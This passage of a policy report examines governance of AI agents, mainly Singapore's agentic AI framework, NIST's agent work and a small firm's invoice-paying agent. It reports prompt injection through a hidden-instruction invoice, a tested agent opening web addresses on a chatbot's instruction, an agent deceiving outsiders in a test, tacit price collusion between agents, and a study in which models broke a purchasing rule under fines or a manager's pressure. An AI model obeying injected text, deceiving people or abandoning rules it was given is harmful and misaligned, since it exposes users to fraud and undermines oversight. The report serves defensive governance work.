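| Anthropic's four breaches | Probably not | Possible, especially where the model took user data | Yes |
| Meta's breach | Probably not, without evidence of deception | Depends on the harm | Yes |
| AISI's test | No, because the agent deceived outsiders | Probably not, because AISI found no harm | Yes |
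| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
| False tip to police | No | Probably not | Probably |

The definition that covers the most events is therefore voluntary, and the binding ones mostly apply only after someone has been harmed.

### Incidents at the small firm

Most of these rules don't cover the 20-person firm's problems, which are much less serious. When its agent sends €40,000 to the wrong supplier, nobody dies and no infrastructure fails. The payment isn't clearly a control incident either, because the firm had told the agent to pay that invoice and the agent did it badly. It would more clearly be one if the agent had bypassed the €1,000 approval limit, since the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The agencies' practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that use them.

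The €6,000 invoice with hidden instructions may have to be reported under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, even though it is not a control incident. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its main requirements apply. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the firm installed its agent as software, the vendor might have to report the attack, but this again depends on whether a model's tendency to obey hidden text counts as a vulnerability.

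The vendor also has to hear about the attack before it can report it. The firm will call its bank and perhaps the police, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not require it to tell the vendor. If the same invoice fools 200 firms, each may treat its loss as an isolated fraud while the vendor sees only a few support requests. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work, along with better ways to share incident information.

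## Guidance written for agents and what it adds

In January 2026, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published advice on how to divide responsibility for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 in May. The framework is for organisations that use agents, including those that buy them from a vendor, so the small firm is among its intended readers. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

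### Limits set in advance

Older instruments mostly set requirements for an AI system's outputs, such as accuracy. Singapore's framework starts with what the agent can access. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A coding agent that decides for itself how to search all the files but cannot change any of them has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

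A limit on the action-space holds however badly the model behaves. Suppose the firm's agent makes 400 payments a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A better model might cut the mistakes from four to two, but one of those two could still be the €40,000 payment. A €1,000 limit in the payment software doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, but none of them can cost more than €1,000 unless somebody approves the payment. If the software also caps payments at €3,000 a day, the firm knows the most it can lose in a day without approval, even if it doesn't know how often the model errs.

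This approach does little about harm that an agent can do within its permissions. IMDA's list of risks includes biased choices of vendors and job candidates. An agent that can only read applications can still rank them unfairly, so somebody has to check its rankings.

Computer-use systems are also harder to limit. IMDA points out that they can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser. Removing tools from such an agent achieves little, because a single tool gives it all these abilities. The organisation has to limit the agent in other ways, such as restricting the account it logs in with or allowing it to visit only approved websites.

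### How Singapore rates risk

The framework has four parts:

1. Assess the risks and set limits before using the agent.
2. Make people accountable for the agent, and decide when it needs their approval.
3. Build in technical controls, test the agent and monitor it in use.
4. Tell users what the agent can do, and train those who work with it.

For the first part, IMDA lists factors that affect how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Most of the examples below are IMDA's.

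| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Severity | Summarises internal meetings | Makes payments |
| Data | Severity | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| External systems | Both | Uses only internal tools | Reads the open web |
| Scope of actions | Severity | Can only read a database | Can change it, or operate a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Severity | Schedules meetings | Emails outsiders or enters contracts |
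| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task | Likelihood | Lists action points from a meeting | Applies a complicated data-sharing policy |
| Supplier | Likelihood | The organisation itself | A vendor that discloses little |
| System | Likelihood | One agent | Several agents that make decisions together |

The framework gives these factors no weights, so two organisations could rate the same agent differently. One of its case studies shows how a company might turn them into a decision. Dayos, a business software company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

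- For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these actions biweekly.
- For about 30%, such as corrections to the company's accounting categories, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

This design is sensible because the agent's freedom depends on the action it proposes, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the agent as a whole is safe. But Dayos puts access requests in the first tier and treats everything there as fully reversible. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the recipient read before the next audit.

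Once an organisation has chosen a use, IMDA recommends giving the agent only the tools and data it needs and having it follow a set procedure where the task allows. It prefers limits that software enforces over instructions in a prompt. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. Under that rule, if the firm's employee could approve payments only up to €5,000, the employee's agent could not have sent €40,000.

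The organisation then decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also leaves that decision to the organisation, so the firm could follow it and still let an agent pay any account. That choice is harder to defend under Singapore's framework, which specifically recommends least privilege and approval for payments. But the framework doesn't forbid it, since most of its recommendations are measures that organisations "should consider".

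### Approval, testing and training

The second part recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions. If an organisation required approval for every email and payment, its staff would soon stop reading the requests. Elsewhere, the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more workable. The firm's €1,000 rule fits this approach.

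The May version added ways to find out whether approval still works. Baker McKenzie highlights two of them, how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. Both are easy to measure but ambiguous, since a manager who approves 99% of payments may be clicking without reading or may have a very good agent. The occasional fake invoice used by the manager's firm would help to tell the difference. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the approver can't be reached, as the firm's rule already does.

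Under the third part, organisations test whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and calls the right tools with the right inputs. They should run each test several times, because the same instruction can produce different actions. After launching the agent gradually, they keep monitoring it and review it when something relevant changes. A model update can trigger a full review even if it would not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

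Google and three Singaporean government agencies tried some of these tests on computer-use agents. In one exercise, an agent helped people apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether it left out personal details that the application didn't need. It included them in what IMDA calls a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. In another exercise, the agent tested chatbots, and in some instances it opened arbitrary web addresses after receiving instructions to.

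The proposed remedies differ in strength. A list of permitted websites would stop the agent from opening the wrong address, whatever a chatbot told it. For the personal details, the case study suggests more specific prompts, a kind of control that IMDA generally considers less reliable. There may be no better option for now, because software can't easily tell which facts about a person's life are relevant to a benefit claim.

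The last part concerns users. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Staff need training in the agent's common failures. They also need enough practice to do essential work by hand, such as paying suppliers, because the owner will hesitate to switch the agent off if nobody at the firm remembers how.

### Several agents at once

The framework's May version also added a discussion of agents that work together, which may interpret the same request differently or have conflicting goals. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly while a second agent blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at different companies could also settle on higher prices by watching each other, without any instruction to collude. A third problem is sprawl, where an organisation has so many agents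 that it loses track of them.

IMDA recommends a central register of agents, separate permissions for each one, and structured messages between them where possible. It is harder to hide an instruction in a message with fixed fields for an order number and a quantity than in free text. IMDA also recommends testing agents both separately and together, and checking what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one.

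These measures suit agents that belong to one organisation. The firm can't test a supplier's agent or inspect its memory, and IMDA acknowledges that interactions with outside agents are harder to anticipate. The drug company MSD faces a related problem with agents built into vendors' software, which it confines by default to those vendors' products so they can't act across its other systems. The firm could similarly let its agent exchange order forms with a supplier's agent but have it ignore any other messages.

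### NIST's initiative

NIST launched its programme for agents on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. For the first, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* mentions technical meetings and analyses of gaps in existing standards.

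Most of the agent documents that NIST has published this year fit the third strand.

| Subject | Published | Planned or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Request for information, summary of the replies, draft taxonomy of attacks | Final taxonomy, security overlays for agents |
| Identity | Concept paper, blog posts | Possible demonstration project |
| Incidents | Ten voluntary practices, with NSA and CISA | Method for scoring severity |

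The taxonomy is the newest of these. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks on agents by factors such as the attacker's goals and knowledge, and describes ways to reduce them. A common vocabulary will help people who write later standards, but it doesn't specify what the firm's agent should be allowed to do. The identity work could be more practical, but NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) left open whether a demonstration would follow, since public feedback was to help determine the project's scope and feasibility.

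So far, the initiative offers less to companies that use agents than Singapore's framework does. The initiative's larger aim is to create common standards, which take longer to write but could eventually apply to far more products.

The initiative may also lack resources. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, the NIST centre behind it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The story also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. The centre still publishes guidance, however. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating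 SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Other regulators

Data protection authorities have also begun to write about agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agents and data protection as part of its work with foreign counterparts, including those in the G7. It also mentions commentary by the UK's ICO and Spain's AEPD. These bodies enforce binding law, so ignoring their views is riskier than ignoring IMDA's. But their powers concern personal data, so they can do little about other problems, such as a payment that goes to the wrong company.

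Spain's rule of thumb is the closest of these to Singapore's approach. It calls for human oversight when an agent combines untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action, and a firm can apply it without knowing how accurate the model is.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has drafted more technical advice, which IMDA recommends for taint tracing, a method in which an organisation maps every route that untrusted data could take through its system. The small firm would start with an email from a stranger and follow its text into the model, the agent's memory and each tool the model can call. Any route that ends at the payment software or the outgoing mail needs a limit somewhere along it.

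### Whether anyone uses the guidance

More than 60 companies commented on the January version of the framework, and the May version has case studies from organisations including Tencent, Workday and the Singaporean bank OCBC. This is the best evidence that organisations are paying attention to the guidance, even though it is voluntary.

This evidence shows interest in the framework, but the case studies don't show that it changed what anyone did. GovTech, the government's technology agency, describes a phased launch of coding agents that began in October 2025, three months before the framework existed. This is unsurprising, since IMDA set out to collect current practice. It invited organisations to submit examples of good practice, so companies whose agents had caused trouble had little reason to reply. The examples do show that the framework's advice is workable, at least for organisations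 with technical staff.

Other governments could adopt the framework. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Singapore leads the working group on AI governance in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. The ministry also said in January that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents. Buyers could write these into contracts more easily than general principles.

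Purchasing rules could give voluntary guidance more force. Pillsbury thinks NIST's agent work may come to influence those rules, but most of the documents from that work don't exist yet.

Courts could use the guidance too. If the firm sued its vendor for negligence, it could cite Singapore's framework as evidence that a careful company would have limited payments in software. The vendor could cite the same framework to argue that the firm should have set a limit itself. No court seems to have treated the framework as a standard of care in a reported case yet. However, legislators have given older guidance some legal effect. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The law mainly prohibits certain deliberate abuses of AI,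 so the protection would rarely matter for a mistaken payment.

### A rule about toner

Even if an organisation adopts a rule, its agent may not follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with 12 language models. Each acted as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat and had to choose one of five vendors for toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800, while the cheapest with ISO 14001, an environmental certificate, charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver.

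The model's instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation in one of three ways. The first was a command to use certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The second was a neutral statement that a regulation covered such purchases, and the third was a statement that certification was optional but other vendors might cost extra. The researchers also varied the penalty, from none, through a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, to a $7,200 fine with a likely one.

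A buyer who cared only about money would ignore the $2,400 fine, because the cheapest vendor charges $2,400 less than the cheapest certified one and an audit is unlikely. The $7,200 fine would change the decision only if its probability were above one third (2,400 ÷ 7,200).

The table shows how often half of the models chose a certified vendor in four of these combinations.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral, no fine | Optional, large fine |
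|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |

Ten of the 12 models obeyed a plain command every time when the instructions mentioned no fine. But mentioning a small fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. The paper describes the effect as present in all the models, but five stayed at 100% in this comparison.

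Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. These figures probably exaggerate how often the models broke a clear rule, because they appear to include trials in which the instructions made certification optional, so choosing a cheaper vendor broke no rule. The neutral instructions, as the paper quotes them, don't mention certification.

The results on workplace pressure are more worrying for the small firm. Models often abandoned the rule when a manager with a tight budget asked them to save money. Including company policies in the instructions reduced this but did not eliminate it. An owner in a hurry could have the same effect on an invoice agent by writing "just get these paid today".

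A search of the logs for the regulation would have found most of the violations. In 96% of more than 6,000 cases, the regulation appeared in the model's stated reasoning before the model broke it. The share of violations in which it never appeared ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and two of the more compliant models had the highest rates.

The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, and the models it tested only named a vendor in a chat, without placing an order. Newer agents may well do better, but the experiment still supports IMDA's preference for limits outside the model. If the purchasing software lists only certified vendors, it doesn't matter how a model weighs a fine against a discount. An organisation can't turn every rule into a software setting. It would do well to state the remaining rules as plain commands, without mentioning the penalty, and test the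 particular model under pressure.

### Singapore's framework at the small firm

The firm's agent does badly on most of the framework's factors because it makes payments, can open job applications, reads email from strangers and comes from an outside vendor. In a case study on OpenClaw, IMDA advises against creating one all-powerful agent and suggests several with narrow roles instead.

The firm could therefore use two agents. One would read invoices and prepare payments, and the other would read job applications but have no access to the bank. Hidden text in a CV could then distort a shortlist but not trigger a payment. The split might also make the firm's legal position clearer, because paying bills and hiring staff are separate purposes. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, a vendor could not escape the high-risk class by dividing a hiring agent into modules.

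For the payments, the firm could copy part of the setup described in a case study from Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the personnel director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank details.

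A weekly credential for the invoice agent could name the approved suppliers and cap total payments. Each supplier would also need its own limit, because if the firm expected €50,000 of bills that week, the €40,000 payment to the wrong supplier would fit under the cap. Terminal 3 also sells privacy technology, and it mentions no failures in its account of its own system.

Some of the framework is too elaborate for a 20-person firm. It divides responsibilities among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, while the firm has an owner and an office manager. The firm also depends on its vendor for separate identities, detailed logs and narrow permissions. IMDA advises buyers who can't get these features to look for another product or give the agent less to do.

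The AI Act requires none of the following for an agent sold only to pay invoices. Even for a high-risk recruitment agent, it will require less on these points than Singapore recommends.

| Singapore's recommendation | Closest rule in the AI Act for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access its task needs | Appropriate cybersecurity, with no express rule on least privilege |
| Give each agent an identity tied to a responsible person or department | None |
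| Require approval for irreversible and high-stakes actions | Effective human oversight, but generally no approval of each action |
| Measure how often and how quickly people override the agent | Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
| Review the agent when its model or tools change | New assessment only after a substantial modification |
| Test agents together before use | Monitoring of interaction with other AI systems after release, where relevant |
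| Keep staff able to do the work by hand | None |

The most valuable parts are separate agents, a saved list of accounts and a limit for each supplier, and the firm could set these up in an afternoon if its vendor and bank offer the settings. The reviews and staff training would take longer, and a busy owner will probably skip them unless a customer, an insurer or a court asks about them.
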